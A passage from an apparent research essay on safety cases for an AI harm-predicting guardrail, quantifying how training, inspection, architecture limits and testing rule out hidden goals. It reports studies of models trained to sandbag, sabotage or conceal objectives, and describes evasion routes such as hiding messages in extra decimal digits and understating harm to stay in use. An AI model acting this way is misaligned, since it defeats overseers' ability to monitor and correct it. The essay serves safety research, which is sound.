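Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety cases, leaves experts to judge whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one. They explain that several sources of evidence about the same claim can be pooled, while evidence about different claims has to be joined by "and" or "or". The three findings above are different claims, so a team can pool them only after linking each one to "no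 goal" with its own bridging premise.

Herd and colleagues also require a justification for every step, with two estimates: confidence in the conclusion if the premise is true, and confidence in it if the premise is false. The second estimate is useful here because a predictor that kept memory might still have no goal. If a leg fails, the claim loses some support but may still be true, so the doubts calculated above are upper limits on the doubt about the claim.

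An argument that looks disjunctive can turn out to be conjunctive in two ways. First, the bridging premises in the table are very strong, so a careful team will probably weaken them. The team might claim only that its search would have found any goal that affects many answers. It then needs other legs to rule out the remaining goals. If no leg covers every kind of goal, the conclusion needs several legs at once. Each leg can still raise confidence through its Bayes factor, but none can fully replace the others.

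One leg may also support another leg's bridging premise. A team might argue that its coin problems are a fair test because an inspection showed that the predictor uses the same internal calculation for coin problems and guardrail questions. If the inspection method is unreliable, the comparison with exact posteriors loses its support too.

### The argument as a tree

A tree can show the full argument for a guardrail. "ALL" marks a junction where every branch must hold, and "ANY" marks one where a single branch is enough.

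- **This predictor is acceptable for screening this agent's actions. ALL of:**
  - Its harm estimates are accurate enough.
  - Actions that are tolerable individually do not add up to a serious risk.
  - It has no goal strong enough to matter. **ALL of:**
    - The company deploys the same network that the evidence describes.
    - At least one leg is sound. **ANY of:**
      - *Training.* **ALL of:** the training records are accurate, the premises of LawZero's theorem hold, and the theorem covers every harm that matters for this use.
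      - *Exact comparison.* **ALL of:** the predictor matches the posterior on test problems, and a goal would have prevented this.
      - *Coherence.* **ALL of:** the predictor's answers are consistent, and a goal would have made them inconsistent.
      - *Inspection.* **ALL of:** the search found no goal, and it would have found one.
      - *Architecture.* **ALL of:** the restrictions are in force, and no goal strong enough to matter can operate within them.

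The only junction marked "ANY" in this tree is near the bottom. Strengthening the legs below it does not reduce the doubt in the other main branches. If the no-goal branch had the 5.8% doubt calculated earlier and the other two main branches had 5% each, the union bound would guarantee at least about 84% confidence in the top claim. Removing all doubt about goals would raise that minimum only to 90%.

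The "ANY" label is also the least certain. It is correct only if each leg's bridging premise is as strong as the tree requires and does not depend on another leg.

### What restrictions on the design can exclude

The architectural evidence differs most from the rest. Reviewers can check a restriction by reading the code, in some cases before training starts, and a network cannot satisfy it by behaving well on tests. Reviewers can therefore be nearly certain that the restriction holds, so almost all the doubt is about the bridging premise, which links the restriction to an absence of goals.

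One restriction prevents the predictor from keeping memory between questions, but the predictor could still have a goal fixed in its weights. Bengio and colleagues call this restriction only "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state.

The surrounding software can also restore the predictor's memory. Suppose the software includes past answers in later questions, and the predictor gives probabilities to six decimal places. The last four digits could carry any of 10,000 messages from one answer to the next while hardly changing the forecast. Rounding the answers would remove most of this channel. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe test agents that were supposed to work separately but left each other notes in a shared software service.

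A predictor without tools cannot send messages or copy itself to another computer. This excludes goals that it could pursue only by acting directly. But the predictor could still choose its answers for their effects, for example by giving a low harm estimate to another system's dangerous action.

### Limits on unwritten reasoning

Designers can also limit how much reasoning a network does without writing it down. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It makes one pass through its layers for each token, and each pass takes the earlier tokens as input. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a long chain of reasoning has to go through the text, where people can read it.

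*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the computation a network can do between readable steps. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of basic operations the network can carry out without passing through something readable. An operation that combines numbers takes two at a time, and operations that can run simultaneously count as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one.

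Google's Gemma 3 models have calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. These are upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible version of a network's calculation is probably intractable. Overestimating depth is safer than underestimating it when the aim is to limit hidden reasoning.

Depth is relevant to goals because planning seems to need it. Under widely believed conjectures in computer science, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the theory describes how difficulty grows with problem size, not how much planning fits into 4,490 steps.

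Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that reviewers can settle before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. For a standard language model, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token inside the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 values and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Design changes affect it very differently:

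| Change | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Doubling the length of the text | Adds about 1 per layer |
| Keeping memories as ordinary text | None |
| Running the same layers repeatedly in a loop | Multiplies the depth of the loop by the number of repetitions |
| Reasoning in internal states instead of text | Multiplies it by the number of reasoning steps |
| Storing internal states as memories | Grows with each link in a chain of memories, with no fixed limit |
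| Training the network to do several reasoning steps in one pass | None |

If the network in the example reasoned for 1,000 steps in its internal states, its depth would be about 4.9 million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. The table also shows that the limit on unwritten reasoning depends partly on the limit on memory, because a network that stores its internal states can continue its unwritten reasoning from one question to the next.

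Depth measures how much serial reasoning could go unwritten, not how much reasoning the network actually hides or whether the text it writes is honest. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the network learned to produce it from human-understandable data and still treats it as that kind of data, even if later training has garbled it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that language models can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, although in tests they have struggled to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning.

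OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that low depth may not be enough. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, yet OpenAI's chief scientist has put its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, and that this may have contributed to the difficulty, but the cause is unclear.

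It is also unclear how the measure would apply to LawZero's predictor. A direct answer takes one pass, so its depth is easy to bound. A reasoned answer also uses statements from the Explainer, and these would break up the hidden calculation only if they count as readable. Otherwise, the depth would build up over the whole chain of reasoning. To count them as readable, Sheffield and colleagues require the network to start out imitating human-understandable material, but Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoid starting from a language model.

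### A goal that survives all three restrictions

Each restriction excludes some goals and only makes others harder to pursue:

| Restriction | Excludes | Makes harder | Leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Plans that need the network's own record of past answers | Coordinating many answers | A fixed rule in the weights |
| No tools | Acting on the world other than through answers | Getting information that the questions do not supply | Misleading people or software that rely on the answers |
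| Low opaque depth | Long new plans worked out in a single pass | Adapting a deception to an unfamiliar situation | Short rules learned in training |

A network could have learned to understate harm whenever a proposed program would help keep it in use, and this goal fits every entry in the last column. The network would need no tools or record of past answers, and recognising such a program might take no more depth than honestly estimating its effects. The bridging premise for the architecture leg is therefore false as written in the tree, and these restrictions alone cannot establish the no-goal claim.

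The restrictions can still reduce doubt. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 90% probability of no goal, 7% for goals that the restrictions would exclude and 3% for goals that could survive them. Confirming the restrictions lowers the probability of a goal from 10% to 3/93, or about 3.2%. Checking the code more carefully cannot lower it further. The other parts of the argument then need only rule out short, fixed rules that skew the answers.

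### How to settle the structure

Reviewers can find out which structure a case has by listing every bridging premise and its support. They then suppose that one premise is false, cross out everything that relies on it, and check whether a complete leg remains. They should repeat this for each premise and for combinations of premises. If every leg relies on the same premise, such as that the company deploys the network it examined, the case is conjunctive at that point, however many legs it has. A surviving leg is complete only if it excludes every goal that matters.

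Suppose a team presents four legs: training, exact comparison, inspection and architecture. Each has a 20% doubt, and these doubts are independent. If any one leg were enough, the joint doubt would be 0.2^4, or 0.16%. But when reviewers read the bridging premises, they find that only training is enough by itself. The team relies on inspection to show that the network treats test problems and guardrail questions alike, on the architecture's restrictions to narrow what the inspection has to look for, and on inspection and comparison to rule out the short rules that the restrictions allow. All three must hold, so they form one leg with a doubt of 1 − 0.8^3, or 48.8%. The joint doubt is therefore 0.2 × 0.488, or about 9.8%, roughly 60 times the original figure.

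The team could reduce the joint doubt without adding a leg. If it could show, without relying on the inspection or the restrictions, that the comparison covers guardrail questions and would expose any goal that matters, the comparison would stand alone. Inspection and architecture would still depend on each other, with a combined doubt of 36%. The joint doubt would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.36, or about 1.4%.

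## What it is worth to search for a hidden goal and find none

The argument from inspection assumes that a search would have found any goal strong enough to matter. No current method justifies that assumption, but if a search would find most such goals, finding none is still some evidence that there are none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds a goal that is there, which researchers have started to measure on networks with planted goals.

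### The Bayes factor of a null result

A null result is a search that raises no alarm. The search's sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm when the network has a goal, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when the network has none. A network with a goal therefore produces a null result with probability 1 − sensitivity, and a network without one does so with probability 1 − false-alarm rate. The Bayes factor is

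(1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

This number multiplies the odds that the network has a goal, so anything below 1 is reassuring. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% suspicion of a goal, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the search has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The factor is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A null result changes the odds to about 1 to 20, a suspicion of 4.7%. With other sensitivities, the same reviewer would end up here:

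| Sensitivity | Bayes factor | Suspicion after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.12% |

Finding no hidden goal is evidence that there is none only if the search's sensitivity is higher than its false-alarm rate. When both are 10%, a null result is no evidence either way. If a search flagged clean networks more often than networks with goals, a null result would be evidence that the network has a goal.

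The false-alarm rate matters much less when the search finds nothing than when it raises an alarm. If the rate rose from 10% to 40%, the reviewer's suspicion after a null result would be 6.9% instead of 4.7%. An alarm would raise the reviewer's suspicion from 10% to 40% at the lower rate, but only to 14% at the higher one.

### When nobody knows the sensitivity

Suppose the reviewer thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. For a single search, only the average of 60% matters, so a null result still leaves a suspicion of 4.7%.

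Uncertainty about the search's sensitivity matters when the team repeats the search. Suppose the team runs the same kind of search five times on fresh questions and finds nothing. If the sensitivity is exactly 60% and the results are independent, the suspicion would fall to 0.19%. If the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the suspicion would fall only to 1.6%, about eight times as much. This is because, if the network does have a goal, the first null result raises the chance of the lower sensitivity from 50% to 87.5%. The second search would then have only a 37.5% chance of finding the goal. Null results from different methods can also be weaker evidence than they seem if the methods share a cause of failure.

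Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty about a search's sensitivity. A team that finds all three goals planted in a trial can be 95% confident only that its search's sensitivity is above about 37%, because a search with that sensitivity would find all three about one time in 20.

### What researchers look for inside a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a question. To look for a goal, researchers might train a probe to tell from the activations whether an outcome would keep the network in use. If the probe works, the network represents that information, but it may do so only because the question calls for it. Researchers also have to guess the goal before they can train the probe.

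Sparse dictionaries avoid that guess. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People or programs then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, but someone still has to recognise what the labels mean. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The dictionary produced a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI agents doing the search mostly went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

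Researchers can also look for circuits (groups of components that together carry out a calculation) that evaluate future states. A network that chooses outputs for their effects might use such a circuit to compare those effects. But a network that has learned a short, fixed rule doesn't need to evaluate anything when it produces an output.

For all three methods, researchers have to separate what a network represents from what determines its output. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts in the question. In one scenario, the decision was whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts included whether logging was switched on. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict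 its other decisions.

When the models explained their rules honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient attribution, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that most of the tools mainly detected which facts were in the question, while gradients detected which of those facts affected the decision.

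### Finding planning in chess and Sokoban networks

Games provide the best evidence that researchers are able to find a circuit for evaluating the future. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead to later moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position.

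"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" gives three kinds of evidence that the network considers future moves. Changing the activations on squares involved in those moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some of its components carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. The probe alone shows only that the information is present, so the claim that the network uses it depends on the experiments that changed the activations.

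Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their agent had no built-in planner. They trained probes for concepts that a plan would need, watched plans form in the activations, and checked that altering the plans changed the agent's behaviour. The agent's method resembled a search forwards and backwards at the same time. It started forming plans at about the point in training when it began to benefit from extra time to compute.

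These are real successes, but the researchers had advantages that people examining a predictor would lack. They knew what the game rewards and could work out good moves independently, so they knew what a plan should look like. Jenner and colleagues also concentrated on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but that how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. A team that studied the wrong positions could therefore easily have found little planning.

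Finding a planner doesn't show that it controls the output either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles where the network seems to lose the right answer, and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead. With a predictor, the more likely mistake is to take planning as a sign of a goal. A network that forecasts a chess player's next move may need to plan as the player would, even if the network has no goal.

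### Detection rates on planted goals

Researchers measure sensitivity by training an undesirable behaviour into a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams in a 2025 study found a hidden objective that the model had learned to conceal. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one objective, so it can't show how detection varies between objectives. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

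AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model, writing up to a fixed amount of text, and made ten guesses at what had been planted. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times, and counted a run as a success if any of the guesses was right.

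With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and with the best additional tool it succeeded in 58.0%. Success varied so much between behaviours that these averages are poor estimates for individual ones. Chat alone found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When the agent was given a set of automatically generated test conversations, it found deference more often than concern for animal welfare, in 41 runs compared with 37.

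These success rates can't go directly into the formula. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to find, and there is no false-alarm rate. Allowing the agent ten guesses also makes success easier, and under the same rules it would have to make ten guesses even about a clean model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include clean models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed), and a second team had to identify them. The first team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to provoke false alarms. An easier practice game came first, with five other models:

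| | Sandbagging models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Practice game, 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game without training access, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game with training access, 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The team flagged the same number of sandbagging models each time, but the value of a null result changed. Taken at face value, the practice game gives a Bayes factor of 0.5. In the second row, the team concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate a weaker model. In the third row the factor is 0.5/0.33, or 1.5, so a null result would make sandbagging more likely. Taylor and colleagues say that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates, so these factors could easily be far off. Still, the games show how much false alarms can reduce the value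 of a null result when someone is trying to cause them. One of the clean models the team flagged was a copy of the trusted model they were using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing.

A more recent trial went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. This is good evidence that an audit can catch a model that makes little effort to hide, though three saboteurs is a small sample.

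### The kinds of access that helped

In the sandbagging games, permission to train the models was the most useful kind of access. When the second team trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a test question, its scores jumped, which exposed the sandbagging. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Training it on a correct solution to one of those exercises would probably have exposed it too, but the team ran out of time to try. Training Oak on other tasks didn't help.

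Oak is the more worrying comparison for a guardrail. Training a predictor on correct answers to coin problems might still leave its harm estimates skewed, and researchers have no correct answers to train it on for many guardrail questions.

In AuditBench, the three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and collected the target model's responses. The same techniques without the helper model did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agents rarely used them well. Tools that read the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly reduced it for those trained hardest not to confess. A predictor that returns only a probability gives prompting methods much less output to examine, so a search would have to depend more on the predictor's internals, where the tools are currently weaker.

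Human review also still matters. In Treutlein and colleagues' trial, the automated agent's overall report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but averaging across thousands of conversations hid them. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Access to a reference model, a version from before the behaviour was planted, can also make the behaviour much easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that their strongest results generally required one, because it let researchers see what had changed. A predictor trained from random weights has no such reference model. Its developers could compare it with a version saved earlier in training, but the two would differ in everything the network had learned since, and the earlier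 one might already have the goal.

### Planted goals and goals that arise by accident

Sensitivity measured on planted goals may overstate a search's sensitivity to goals that arise in training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in its activations. A goal that developed gradually, alongside the model's other abilities, might be spread more thinly through the activations.

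Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They trained small models to have three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then created more models by distillation, training a fresh model of a different design on a quirky model's output.

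One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. For models distilled from teachers trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the rate was 5.6%. If the first two rates were the sensitivities of a search with no false alarms, a null result would lower a 10% suspicion to 6.1% for a directly trained model and 8.5% for a distilled one. How well the oracle works on one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on another.

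The error can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a behaviour often damages a model, sometimes so badly that it repeats itself in ordinary conversation. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which translates activations at intermediate layers into words. The planted behaviour was easier to see in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A healthy network might therefore be easier to read than one damaged by planting, at least with this tool.

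The first team in Taylor and colleagues' study designed its sandbagging models to defeat the other team's methods. Taylor and colleagues note that this could make those models harder to detect than ones that start sandbagging by accident. If a goal arose by accident, nobody would have designed it to escape detection, so it would not be deliberately hidden unless the network itself could conceal it.

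Researchers arguably don't need perfectly realistic planted goals if they can make some that are harder to find than natural ones. A search that still finds 80% of those should find at least 80% of natural goals. If the planted goals are easier to find than natural ones, the search's success rate on them should be an upper limit instead. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models.

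The weak point is that we can't reliably tell which cases are harder. Diluting the training examples with unrelated text is supposed to make a quirk less obvious, but in Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it lowered detection in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of difficulty also varied by quirk and by tool. Hard cases can therefore bound the gap only if they are varied enough that a natural goal is unlikely to be harder to find than all of them. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks introduced earlier in training to be harder to find, but nobody seems to have tested this on a network that had a goal from near the start of training.

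### Searching until nothing turns up

A search of a network's internals involves many choices, such as which layers to examine, which questions to ask and what score counts as an alarm. Suppose a probe raises an alarm. The team decides that the probe was badly calibrated, trains a better one and tries again. After a second alarm, the team concludes that the probe detected the network's model of some other agent's goal. The third search finds nothing, and the team reports that result.

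Each decision may be sensible, but the procedure would eventually clear almost any network. With a sensitivity of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and independent searches, a reviewer who starts with a 10% suspicion should end up with:

| Searches | Team stops at the first null result and reports only that | Team runs every search and all find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Up to 3 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
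| Up to 5 | 9.3% | 0.2% |

Stopping early does no harm if the team reports every result, because under Bayes' rule a full record supports the same conclusion whatever made the team stop. But leaving out the alarms misleads readers. Two alarms followed by a null result have a Bayes factor of (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 16, which raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 64%. A reader who heard only about the last search, and assumed it was the only one, would put the probability at 4.7%.

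Scientists in other fields deal with this by pre-registration, writing down the method and the analysis before collecting the data. The auditing studies already do part of this. Sheshadri and colleagues set in advance how much the agent could write and how many guesses it had, and Taylor and colleagues set the time limits and the conditions for winning. Winning required at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confidence that any clean model was. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried more methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Some looked promising, but they say this isn't strong evidence that those methods would have worked during the game.

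A protocol for searching a predictor should state which methods the team will use, on which questions, for how long, what counts as an alarm, and when to discard a method. Before relying on a probe for deception, Taylor and colleagues' second team told each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's score rose. The score didn't rise on Oak, so the team rightly ignored the probe there. The probe correctly indicated deception on Cedar, but the team didn't trust it enough to act. A written rule might have made them act, but it could also have made them act on the false alarms that double negatives caused in other models.

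A strict protocol can keep a good investigator from following unexpected leads. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor succeeded by using his judgement about which conversations to read. A protocol can allow such judgement as long as the same people have the same freedom when researchers measure their detection rates. The measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate then include the effects of that judgement. The report should still include every alarm and the reason for dismissing any of them.

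### A trial that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be a blind trial on networks trained from random weights with the same kind of data and the same loss as the predictor. In some of the networks, researchers would break the rule against rewarding consequences, so that a goal developed during training instead of being added at the end. The others would have no planted goal, but some should have harmless peculiarities, such as overestimating every risk. The real predictor would be included under a code name, and the searchers wouldn't know how many of the networks had goals.

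The trial would have to be large. If the searchers found every planted goal of a certain type, they would need 29 networks with that type of goal to be 95% confident that their sensitivity to it was above 90%. Five types would take 145 networks, plus enough clean ones to measure false alarms. The networks would probably have to be much smaller than the real predictor, so the measured sensitivity might not hold at full size.

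The results should give a separate sensitivity for each type of goal. Here is an illustration with a total suspicion of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Type of goal | Suspicion before | Sensitivity | Suspicion after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a prize mentioned in the question | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Staying in use | 5% | 60% | 2.3% |
| Favouring one company's products | 3% | 10% | 3.1% |
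| **Any of these** | **10%** | **51% on average** | **5.7%** |

The suspicion of the third type rises slightly, because the search rarely detects it and finding nothing has made the other two less likely. Raising the sensitivity for the first type from 90% to 100% would lower the total suspicion only from 5.7% to 5.5%. Raising it for the third type from 10% to 60% would lower the total to 4.0%. If the researchers had planted only goals of the first type, they would have reported a sensitivity of 90%, and a reviewer who applied that figure to all three types would have put the remaining suspicion at 1.2%.

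## How far testing alone can go

Testing a predictor's answers looks simpler than searching its internals. Researchers ask the predictor many questions and count the failures, meaning answers that a goal has skewed enough to matter. One confirmed failure would refute the no-goal claim. A long run without failures supports the claim, but how strongly depends on how often a goal would cause a failure.

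### What failure-free tests show

Suppose a predictor fails on a fraction p of the queries it gets in use, and the tests are independent random draws from those queries. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, a predictor with a failure rate of 3/n would pass all n tests about one time in 20. Passing all n tests therefore rules out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

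| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give almost the same figure for 1 in 1,000 and state two assumptions behind it. Testers must pick each question with the same probability that it would come up in real use, and the oracle must report every failure and raise no false alarms.

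Testers have no oracle that gives the right answers to most guardrail questions. They could instead ask the predictor each question twice, with the same evidence but different accounts of what people will do with the answer, and check whether the two probabilities differ. This test would exclude questions about the answer's own effects. It doesn't require right answers, but it can only expose a goal that responds to whatever the testers changed.

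The Bayesian version makes the limits of testing easier to see. Start by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. When m equals n, this is barely more than one half. After 1,000 clean tests, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and only a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. To be 99% confident of a million clean queries in use, testers would need about 99 million clean tests.

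### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for software that runs continuously. They considered requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But engineers with no prior knowledge would need to see the software run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before they could give it a 50% chance of running another billion without failure.

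Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want an even chance that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. They essentially have to believe in advance that it will run that long. A good record for the development method doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If ten earlier systems built the same way all met the target, and the engineers know nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%.

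In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Common faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to test again afterwards. Developers who retrain a predictor after a failure also have to test it again, because its earlier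 clean tests were of a different network.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If an aircraft controller receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the required level would take over a million years. If it received one input a day, reaching that level would take 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because real-time systems receive inputs constantly, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

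A guardrail predictor may fit the exception better than an aircraft does. If 100 copies each answered one question a second, they could complete 4.6 million tests in about 13 hours. At rates like one in a million, computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than checking the answers and finding 4.6 million questions that resemble the ones the predictor will face.

### Assigning a probability to perfection

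Since testing can't establish a very low failure rate, it may be better to ask whether the system can fail at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the two systems that can shut down the Sizewell B reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could assign some probability to its being perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail.

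Littlewood and Rushby think that careful verification could support a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A single failure invalidates the claim, and the engineers must then replace the system. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts are more comfortable judging whether a system is free of faults. It seems easier to believe that the designers of a simple system got it completely right than that a complex system has faults but almost never fails.

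A trained predictor will certainly make some mistakes, but it could still have no goals at all, and the training argument is a reason to assign this some probability. The comparison with a hard-wired shutdown system isn't exact, because a network is far more complex and might have a goal too faint to matter. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues made a similar change in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, moving from a "possibly perfect" channel to a "quasi-perfect" one.

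Suppose a reviewer starts with a doubt d that the predictor is free of goals, and a predictor with a goal would fail on a fraction p of queries. After n clean tests, the doubt is

d(1 − p)^n ÷ [1 − d + d(1 − p)^n].

Starting from a doubt of 50%, this gives:

| Failure rate if there is a goal | Doubt after 4,603 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | about 4,600 |
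| 1 in 10,000 | 38.7% | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 48.8% | about 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 49.9% | about 4.6 million |

In the last row, the reviewer has learned almost nothing from the tests. The risk on any one query is small, but there is about a 32% chance of at least one failure over the next million queries, which is far too high if one failure could be catastrophic.

Treating all failure rates as equally likely if there is a goal comes close to assuming that any goal would cause frequent failures, because it gives rates below 1 in 1,000 only a 0.1% chance. The reviewer might still make this assumption because it seems neutral and avoids choosing a rate. The same 4,603 tests would then cut the doubt from 50% to about 0.02%.

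Bishop and colleagues' method has a similar weakness when applied to goals. They show that enough tests without a failure can raise confidence that a system is perfect arbitrarily close to certainty, however low it starts. To be conservative, they assume that the better imperfect systems fail at the highest rate the expert's stated beliefs allow. This avoids underestimating the chance of another failure, but it overstates how well testing can show that a system is perfect, because systems that fail more often are easier to catch.

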